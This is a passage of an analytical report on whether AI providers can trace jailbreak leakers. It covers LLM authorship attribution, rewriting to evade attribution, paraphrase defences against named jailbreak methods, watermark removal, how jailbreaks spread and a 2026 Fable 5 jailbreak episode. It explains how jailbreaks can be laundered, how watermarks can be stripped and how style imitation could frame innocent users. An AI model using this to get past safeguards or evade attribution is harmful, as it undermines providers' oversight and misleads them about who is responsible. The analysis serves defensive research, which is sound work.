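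The models' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of the texts in the public datasets, and it was right on 87% of those. A provider could ignore the less certain answers, which would partly solve the open-set problem.

But the models mostly recognise people who have written a lot in public. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, and 2% of those by users with none. This pattern fits a journalist's account in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts, including some from her schooldays. A provider might therefore be able to tell when a prolific jailbreak writer posts under a new name. It would learn little this way about a customer who has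 never published anything, unless it also gave the model that customer's prompts.

Longer reasoning helps a model identify writers it knows only slightly. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 8% to around 40% on 19 Reddit accounts it rated as only slightly familiar, and from zero to 8% on unfamiliar accounts.

The content of a text helps models a good deal in identifying its writer. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Opus 5.5 could name a co-author of 12% from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The content of a typical jailbreak, though, is a technique many people use and a request many people make.

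Models can also search a fixed group of candidates, which is closer to the provider's task. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, among about 89,000 candidates. With the system set to answer only when it would be right 99% of the time, a search by similarity alone found 4.4% of the true matches. Adding language models to compare the 100 closest candidates and check the best one raised this to 45.1%.

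Their system used facts that people had revealed over many posts, such as employers, schools and cities, and everyone in the test had once publicly linked their two accounts. A persona prompt seldom includes details such as its writer's school. Still, a provider could apply the same two steps to its logs, using word counts to draw up a shortlist and then a strong model to compare the jailbreak with each shortlisted customer's prompts. This would probably beat PromptPrint's 64.2% on the same test, since that study used word counts, an encoder and small classifiers that are all simple by current standards.

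### Rewriting by language models

Language models have also become better at hiding who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to make its author harder to identify while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written it.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
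| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting removed almost two-thirds of the correct answers for the unpublished reviews but less than a tenth for the papers, probably because a paper's findings and references stay the same in any wording. Well-known authors also remained easy to identify. Of 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

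Zhang and Zhang found a larger effect with news articles. Their system searched a database of journalists and had the right one among its top three guesses for 15.6% of articles. An ordinary paraphrase by a language model cut this to 3.5%, and a rewrite aimed at the features that had identified the journalist cut it to 1.2%. The ordinary paraphrase had much less effect when the system only had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article. The system's score, which combines missed and false matches, fell from 0.827 to 0.762, where guessing would give about 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which rewriting with open models defeated authorship checks in up to 92% of attempts.

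Texts written by a model from the start are probably the hardest to attribute to a person. Desai and colleagues ran a detector on 1,559 public peer reviews, and it labeled 770 as AI-generated. The models named the reviewer of only 1% to 4% of those. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, so the low rate may partly reflect that reviewers who use AI are less well known. The results might also differ for jailbreaks.

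Such a text can still show which company's model wrote it. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right company for at least 98% of stories and articles generated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They rarely identified the exact model, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A provider that traced a jailbreak's prose to its own model could not rule out any of that model's users from that alone.

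Finally, a jailbreak may resemble a person's writing because somebody else imitated that person's style. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models a sample of an ordinary reviewer's writing, and most could not reproduce the style. The most successful, Gemini 3 Pro, copied whole sentences from the sample. Well-known writers are easier to imitate. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only a username and a community. For 166 users it was very familiar with and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its imitations to the target 45% of the time. The prolific jailbreak writers a provider could most easily recognise are therefore also the easiest to frame.

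## What paraphrasing removes from a jailbreak

The wording of a jailbreak can point to its writer only if the text still has that wording when it reaches the forum. Paraphrasing a jailbreak changes its wording but keeps its technique and request. *Laundering* means changing a jailbreak before publication so that its text no longer points to its source. Whether paraphrasing is enough depends on which parts of the text the exploit needs to work.

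### The layers of a jailbreak

A jailbreak's text has up to four layers, and each could reveal something different.

| Layer | What it may reveal | Does a persona prompt need it? | Does an optimised suffix need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The writer's habits, or fine detail of the variant | Mostly not | Yes |
| Planted mark | The variant or account that the provider marked | No | Possibly, if the mark is a trap token |
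| Framing | The technique | Yes | It has none |
| Request | What the finder wanted | Only to get that particular answer | Only to get that particular answer |

A provider can only plant a mark in a customer's text indirectly. One way is through trap tokens, which Du and colleagues trained into their models. Another is through a watermark, if the person who found the jailbreak asked the provider's own chatbot to write it.

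The request is the easiest layer to replace. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can swap the original request for another, or leave a blank for readers to fill in.

### When a mark survives

If a jailbreak can work without the provider's mark, someone who rewrites it freely and publishes a version that still works may remove the mark without knowing it was there. The provider can count on the mark surviving only if the jailbreak fails without it. Pay-television keys meet this condition, unlike the hidden marks in a film.

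A feature that a jailbreak needs to work can still be useless for tracing. A persona prompt fails without its persona, so every working version has one, but so do the persona prompts other people write. To identify the finder's model variant, the text needs a feature that the exploit requires on that variant but not on the others. A jailbreak with such a feature will often fail on the others, so the provider can already learn much of what the feature reveals by running the text on every variant.

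In the extreme case, the rewriter keeps only the list of variants the original works on and writes a new text that works on the same ones. The new text can then reveal no more about the finder's variant than the list does, which is at most D(p‖t) bits. The signal that Chang and colleagues found is the kind the list carries, because it depends on which prompts break a model and not on anyone's style.

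### The data-processing inequality

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers rewriting in general. Write A for the account, S for its safeguard variant, X for the jailbreak as the finder wrote it and X′ for the rewritten text. The account determines the variant, the variant influences the text, and the rewriter works from the text:

A → S → X → X′

The inequality is I(A;X′) ≤ I(A;X), where I is the mutual information. Rewriting can't increase what the text reveals about the account.

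The proof takes two lines. There are two ways to add up what both texts together reveal about the account, and they have to agree:

I(A;X) + I(A;X′|X) = I(A;X′) + I(A;X|X′)

The term I(A;X′|X) is the information about the account that the rewritten text adds for someone who already has the original. It is zero if the rewriter used no information about the account beyond the original text. The equation then gives I(A;X′) = I(A;X) − I(A;X|X′), so rewriting removes exactly I(A;X|X′) bits of information about the account. This loss is never negative, and it equals the number of bits a provider that had read the rewritten version would still learn from the original.

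The chain above leaves out the account owner's writing habits, which also affect the text. The inequality still holds because it depends only on the last step, from X to X′.

It sets only an upper limit, so a given rewrite may not remove anything. In PromptPrint, replacing words with synonyms removed almost none of the signal, while paraphrasing whole prompts removed part of it.

The condition on the rewriter is easier to break than it might seem. Suppose a jailbreak works on all fifty of a provider's variants, so running it reveals nothing about which one the finder has. The finder rewrites it, and each new version has an even chance of working on any given variant. If the finder tries the versions on their own account and posts the first one that works, the posted text is certain to work on their variant and has an even chance of working on each of the others. It gives the provider just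 under one bit of evidence about the finder's variant, while the original gave none.

That bit came from the variant's answers during the tests. In the equation, I(A;X′|X) is no longer zero, so the rewritten text can reveal more than the original did. How much testing adds depends on how well the new versions transfer between variants. If a version that works on one variant works on 95% of the others, testing adds only 0.07 bits.

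If another forum member does the rewriting and testing, the extra evidence concerns that member's variant and not the finder's.

Rewriting a jailbreak by hand can also make the text more informative about the account it came from, because a customer who rewords a stranger's template adds their own writing habits to it.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

The best evidence of how rewording affects working jailbreaks comes from research on defences. A provider can have a second language model paraphrase every prompt before the main model reads it, hoping to keep the harmless meaning and remove any exploit.

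Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing on 20-token suffixes that a program had optimised against the models Vicuna and Guanaco. They also tested Alpaca.

| Model | Success with the suffix | After paraphrasing | Plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
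| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing reversed almost all of the increase in harmful answers that the suffix had caused. The paraphraser usually restated only the request, since the suffix had no meaning to restate. Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request even without the suffix, so the suffix added little that paraphrasing could remove.

A suffix's success can depend on how its text is split into tokens as well as on its letters. Jain and colleagues also tried splitting the tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text. The success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it did not fall on Falcon, which has a different vocabulary.

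Randomly changing characters can disrupt a jailbreak as much as paraphrasing it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence that gives the model several copies of a prompt, each with some characters changed at random. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of suffix attacks to below 1% on two models.

A later comparison covers jailbreaks in ordinary language as well. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, ran 13 kinds of jailbreak on a version of Vicuna 7B, with 50 harmful requests. These are seven of them:

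| Kind of jailbreak | Success without a defence | Success after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimised with GCG | 82% | 34% |
| Handwritten templates altered by a program (GPTFuzzer) | 88% | 14% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic search (AutoDAN) | 92% | 46% |
| Ciphers | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Translation into less common languages | 36% | 30% |
| Prompts that another model revises after each refusal (PAIR) | 64% | 66% |
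| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 70% | 78% |

Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so the small rises in the last two rows could be chance. The fictional scenes also did less harm than their success rate suggests, because the answers were often just stories or repetitions of the question. SmoothLLM did worse here than in the work that introduced it, leaving the GCG suffixes with a 26% success rate and raising PAIR's to 82%.

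Tuning by a program may predict which jailbreaks fail under paraphrasing better than readability does. Prompts from the genetic search are readable, and they passed almost untouched, at 90%, through a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. But a program had tuned their wording, and paraphrasing halved their success. The altered templates also seem to contradict the idea that readable jailbreaks survive rewording, but the same filter cut their success from 88% to 4%, so they probably weren't ordinary prose.

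PAIR's prompts are the closest in the table to what a customer would write, because the attacking model sees only the target's answers and revises its prompt after each refusal. Paraphrasing did not make these prompts less effective. Whatever the attacking model learned from the refusals was in the prompts' approach, which paraphrasing preserved.

Newer studies have similar results. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) tested a persuasion jailbreak spread over several messages on GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It succeeded 70.0% of the time without a defence and 76.8% after paraphrasing. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 defences on Vicuna 7B and listed paraphrasing among those with limited effect.

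Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, though. Chen and colleagues had 19 automatic judges score the same attacks on an undefended Vicuna model, and the success rates they reported for GCG suffixes ranged from 0% to 95%. A difference between two studies may come from their judges, so comparisons within one study are safer.

All these experiments probably underestimate how far a jailbreak can be reworded and still work. The paraphraser rewrites each prompt once, without knowing which parts the exploit needs or checking that the result works. It may also refuse to restate a harmful request, as Jain and colleagues sometimes found. A person who understands the jailbreak has none of these limitations.

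### What the provider loses

The jailbreaks that work on the most variants tend to be the hardest for a provider to trace. A prompt that works on nearly every variant carries only about a tenth of a bit of information about the finder's variant, and if it works through its meaning, the finder can easily reword it. A suffix that rarely transfers can carry about five bits, and rewording usually breaks it, so the finder has to publish it more or less unchanged.

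Even the five bits are present only if the finder optimised the suffix against their own variant, which customers of a commercial model usually can't do.

Style may be the strongest evidence of who wrote a handwritten jailbreak, but the exploit depends on almost none of it, so the finder can remove much of it with little effect on how well the jailbreak works.

### Text watermarks

Watermarking a chatbot's output could add evidence when a customer has the chatbot write the jailbreak. In principle, the provider could use a different secret key for each account. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, describe several schemes, including a well-known one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each word, the scheme uses the key to choose a random set of "green" tokens and makes them slightly more likely. The provider later counts the green tokens in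 a text and calculates

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of tokens, g the number that are green and γ the share that would be green by chance. In a test with 200-token texts, the average z was 6.24. If γ is one half, that means about 144 green tokens where chance would give 100.

Such a watermark survives light edits because it is spread over the whole text. If editing returns a fifth of the tokens to chance level, the surplus shrinks by a fifth and z falls to about 5.0, still far above 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

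Tracing needs a much stricter threshold. A provider that checks a text against a million account keys at a 5% false positive rate would match about 50,000 innocent accounts. To expect fewer than 0.01 wrong matches, it must require a z-score of at least 5.6, if the scores follow a bell curve. At that threshold, a 200-token jailbreak could lose only about a tenth of its watermark and still be traced. A 1,000-token jailbreak with an equally strong watermark would start with a z-score of about 14 and could lose 60%.

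*Watermarks in the Sand* reviews studies in which paraphrasing had mixed success against watermarks. The paraphrases often left stretches of the text intact or made it worse. But the marking assumption doesn't help the provider, since someone who rewords a whole text changes the marks without having to find them.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues set out to prove that no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark *weak* if it resists only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits, and *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. Their result concerns strong watermarks and makes two main assumptions:

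- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is as good an answer to the original prompt as the marked one.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes in a row can lead from any good answer to any other.

The argument is that a long series of such changes, with the bad ones discarded, produces a text that is almost independent of the original. The changes don't depend on the key, so the final text contains almost no information about it. The detector flags that text only as often as it flags unmarked text.

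In the simpler version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false positive rate. With ε = 0.1, that is 45%. The probability is halved because this version assumes that the changes can reach every good answer only when the starting text is of at least median quality. A longer version extends the assumption to nearly all starting texts and brings the probability close to 1 − ε. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which scheme the provider uses.

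The proof doesn't show how many changes a real text would need, and the assumption that these changes can reach any good answer is hard to check. The assumption fails when a prompt has only one acceptable answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either. In experiments on news articles written by Llama 2 7B, the attack lowered the average z-score from 6.24 to 1.63 for the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and to below 1.5 for two other schemes. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. Longer texts had stronger watermarks before the attack, but the scores after it levelled off.

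The attack preserves a text's quality as an answer but may change its meaning. For a jailbreak, quality would mean whether it still works. If the attacker tests each change on their own safeguard variant, the final text depends on that variant, so the provider can still learn up to D(p‖t) bits by running the text, even though the watermark is gone. An optimised suffix may also stop working after almost any small change, in which case a watermark in it could survive.

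Weak watermarks can still be useful, because a jailbreak that a customer copies from the chatbot and pastes unchanged into a forum would carry the watermark.

### Recognising a reworded jailbreak

Defenders can argue that they can still recognise a reworded jailbreak by its meaning, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) supports this. It describes a defence that compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms to make them look less familiar, but only 232 (16.1%) got past the comparison.

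Only 20 of the 1,440 paraphrased prompts (1.4%) worked on the target model, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The paper suggests that making a jailbreak less recognisable may also weaken it. Part of the drop may simply be because the 1.4% counts only prompts that had already got past the comparison.

If the provider recognises the forum post as a reworded version of a well-known persona prompt, it knows what to filter but not which customer posted it. It could search its logs for the same technique, however customers worded it. Suppose 2,000 of its million accounts have used the technique. If the poster is among them, the search supplies about 9 bits, and the provider still needs another 11 to identify the account. Those 9 bits come from the logs, since the provider uses the text only as the search query.

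The search would be far more powerful for a technique that only one account had ever used. Rewording the jailbreak would not protect that account, because a paraphrase keeps the technique.

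## Deriving a jailbreak again from its idea

Someone who re-derives a jailbreak hears, perhaps in a single sentence, that a certain kind of story or disguise gets past a model, and writes a new jailbreak without ever seeing the original. Someone who paraphrases has the original text and usually follows it point by point, whereas a re-derived jailbreak may share only the technique. The person who found the technique and the person who wrote the published text may also be different customers with different accounts.

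### What passes from one text to the next

Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak and describes the idea to Ben, who writes his own version and posts it. A watermark or trap token in Ana's text can't carry over to Ben's, because he never had her wording. Her habits of punctuation and phrasing don't carry over either.

Ben's text can reveal no more about Ana's account than her description did, as long as he knows nothing else about the account. This follows from the data-processing inequality. A short description reveals little. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 public jailbreaks into ten patterns and found that even inexperienced people could write working jailbreaks. If Ana tells Ben only which of the ten patterns to use, his text carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about her account. It probably carries much less, because thousands of other customers may favour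 the same pattern. A detailed outline would preserve more, such as an odd order of steps or a factual mistake, and a text written from one is closer to a paraphrase.

Ben's text can still contain evidence about Ben, namely his writing habits, the variant he tested his drafts on, and his watermark key if he had the provider's chatbot write the text. That may be enough for a provider that wants to know who posted the jailbreak, but a provider looking for the person who discovered the technique will reach the wrong account. It may even clear Ana if Ben's version fails on her variant.

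### What the idea can still show

Ben's version keeps the technique, which can narrow the search if few people knew it. If *N* of the provider's one million accounts could have known the technique, and the source is one of them, the technique gives log₂(1,000,000/*N*) bits of information about which account is the source. That is 3.3 bits if *N* is 100,000, 10 bits if it is 1,000, and 15.6 bits if it is 20. The provider can't determine *N* from the text, so it has to work it out from its logs or from a list of the people who received a confidential report.

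The date of the post also helps identify the source, who must have known the technique by then. It is most useful when a technique first appears, because once the technique has been on a forum for a month, anyone who reads the forum could have written the next version.

A provider may also have deleted the relevant logs. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days and the finder waits two months before telling anyone, the provider can no longer look up who used the technique first.

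### How jailbreaks spread and change

Early public jailbreaks show how quickly N can grow. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They counted 1,405 jailbreaks among them, from 803 forum accounts.

Of those accounts, 632 (78.7%) shared only one jailbreak, so a provider could not add up evidence over 20 leaks from each of them, as it would have to at t = 0.5. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average. The most prolific, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 over 250 days. That many might be enough to trace someone, but refined versions of the same few jailbreaks would count as only a few leaks.

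Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. About 91% of the 131 groups had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and such a group typically came from two forum accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups each came from 24 accounts and seven sources on average, and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that users share jailbreaks that work and make variants of them, while the others soon disappear.

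Edit distance detects copying and light editing. If someone derived a jailbreak again from its idea, the wording would differ and the new version would land in a separate group. The 131 groups therefore probably represent fewer than 131 ideas, and the study can't show how many of the small groups were re-derivations.

The earliest large group grew out of the persona prompt that gave the study its title. Its first jailbreak appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. One group took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because people on Discord asked others not to post the prompts publicly, where somebody might detect them. A provider watching only Reddit would have seen that jailbreak nearly five months late and taken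 it for new, though any member of the Discord server could have passed it on by then.

Newer figures also suggest that many jailbreaks start on Discord, where 42.9% of those in *PrompTrend* (2025) were first seen. The paper warns that defenders who monitor only formal collections see an attack after a community has already refined it. Jailbreaks rarely worked in its tests, though. Those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub.

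People other than a few specialists may be able to write a good jailbreak, which would make one harder for a provider to trace. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared conversations from specialist jailbreak communities with those from general-purpose platforms and found that most differences in complexity were negligible or small. A simple prompt can still contain a rare idea, so this is only indirect evidence about how many people could have thought of it.

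### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody seems to have measured how often people independently come up with the same jailbreak. Researchers have estimated how often two parties find the same security flaw in a piece of software. Governments care about this rate because they keep some flaws secret to spy with them, and a secret flaw is more dangerous if a criminal is likely to find it too.

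*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, RAND Corporation) studied 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and measured how many of the underlying flaws somebody else found and made public within a given time. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to four software projects and counted those that more than one party had reported.

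| Flaws | Time allowed for a second finder | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Private collection | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Private collection | One year | 5.7% |
| Private collection | 14 years | 40% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | Until the flaw became public | 3.4% |
| Chrome (browser) | Until the flaw became public | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | Until the flaw became public | 14% |
| Android (phone system) | Until the flaw became public | 21.9% |
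| All four projects | Until the flaw became public | 12.7% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that RAND asked how soon the public would learn of the flaws in a secret stockpile, while they asked how often any second party finds a flaw. They later lowered the paper's estimate of 15% to 20% because some of the duplicates in Chrome's records had come from Google's own testing software, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Anyone counting rediscovered jailbreaks could make a similar mistake by treating one person posting under two names as two finders.

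In The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the RAND figures leave out anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret, such as another government. That gap is serious for someone deciding whether to hoard a flaw, but it matters less to a provider examining a forum post, because the provider needs to know how often a second person finds a jailbreak *and publishes it*. The dataset is also small, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls it potentially idiosyncratic.

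These rates affect how well a provider can trace a jailbreak. Suppose its logs show exactly one customer using a technique before it appeared on a forum. Either that customer is behind the post, or someone else thought of the technique independently while using another company's model. Suppose also that one in ten customers who find such a jailbreak publish it. If the chance that an outsider finds and publishes it is 5.7%, the odds are 10 to 5.7 that the customer is responsible, or a probability of about 64%. That probability falls to 44% if the outsider's chance is 12.7%, and rises to 92% if it is 0.87%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a single match in the logs can clearly be a strong lead or leave the customer less likely than not to be responsible.

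Timing doesn't show whether a jailbreak was copied either, because a second version that appears two weeks after the first may have been found independently. More than 60% of the rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw that had gone unnoticed in OpenSSL for three years, within days of each other. Part of the clustering in the Chrome and Android data comes from how Herr and colleagues collected it, since people have little reason to report a flaw again after it becomes public.

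The analogy is loose in other ways. Two reports concern the same software flaw if they lead to the same faulty code, but there is no such test for jailbreaks. People rediscover a technique daily if it is defined to include every fictional frame, but may never do so if it includes only a particular plot. Finding a serious browser flaw usually takes training, while many untrained people can write a jailbreak. A software flaw also belongs to one program, while a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on another's.

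This suggests that the rate is higher for ordinary jailbreaks than for software flaws, but it could be far lower for a universal jailbreak on a well-defended model. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding one. It has since started a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Counting the duplicate submissions could give a first estimate of the rate.

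### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days there were two separate claims that somebody had got past its safeguards. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator made one of them publicly. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relays reporting by SecurityWeek, Anthropic rejected that claim. It said that some of the posted answers hadn't come from Fable 5, that others contained general information already in public sources, and that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

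The second claim came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about its report on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

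Accounts differ on which jailbreak prompted the controls. Hall, writing for 0DIN on 16 June, credits Pliny's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published two weeks later, says the controls came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Anthropic is probably right, since it had by then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and Axios's sources also point to Amazon. On the day the government imposed the controls, its letter gave no details, and Anthropic could say only that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak.

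Nobody had to trace either source, because Pliny posted under a well-known name and Amazon took its findings to officials. According to press reports, the two methods were quite different, so this wasn't a rediscovery. Hall's eleven older jailbreaks worked on the day of release, which adds to the impression that many people were probing the model at once.

If the Amazon technique had been posted anonymously on a forum, the idea would have revealed little about who found it. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the report, and Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If one customer in ten had made a similar request in the three days before the shutdown, the technique would have given only 3.3 bits of information about which customer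 found it.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

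The repair took less than three weeks and didn't depend on knowing who else had used the technique. It may also hold up against re-derived versions, because the classifier targets what the user gets the model to do, which new wording wouldn't necessarily change. The 99% is Anthropic's own figure, though, and it covers the technique in the report. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which tracing wouldn't do.

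### How easy a jailbreak is to find

The discoverability score in Anthropic's draft severity scale, published after the episode, is a rough measure of how many people could have known a technique. It is one of four scores that the scale combines into a level from 0 to 4. A separate score, ease of weaponisation, covers how much work remains once the attacker has the technique.

A high discoverability score means that N is large, so the idea gives almost no evidence about its source. A score of zero can mean that the technique takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. In the first case, the provider can search its logs for accounts with months of persistent attempts. If there are 50 and the source is one of them, that supplies 14.3 bits and leaves 5.6 to find. In the second case, the provider would start with the people who had access to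 the report, though it couldn't exclude an independent discovery.

After a leak, any technique on a public forum gets full marks for discoverability. To trace the leak, the provider has to judge what score the technique would have had the day before the leak. This is easy to get wrong, because a trick often looks obvious once somebody has explained it.

Anthropic uses an example from another axis, capability gain, to show how much the date matters. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could, and Anthropic rates the jailbreak's severity as high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

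Anthropic says it designed Fable 5's defences so that universal jailbreaks would take a great deal of effort to produce. If it succeeded, the most dangerous jailbreaks are the ones the fewest people could have found, and the ideas behind them should narrow the search for the account most. The provider would still need a record of the work. Someone who spent months developing a jailbreak on an open-weight model, and used their account only to check the result, would leave almost nothing in the provider's logs.
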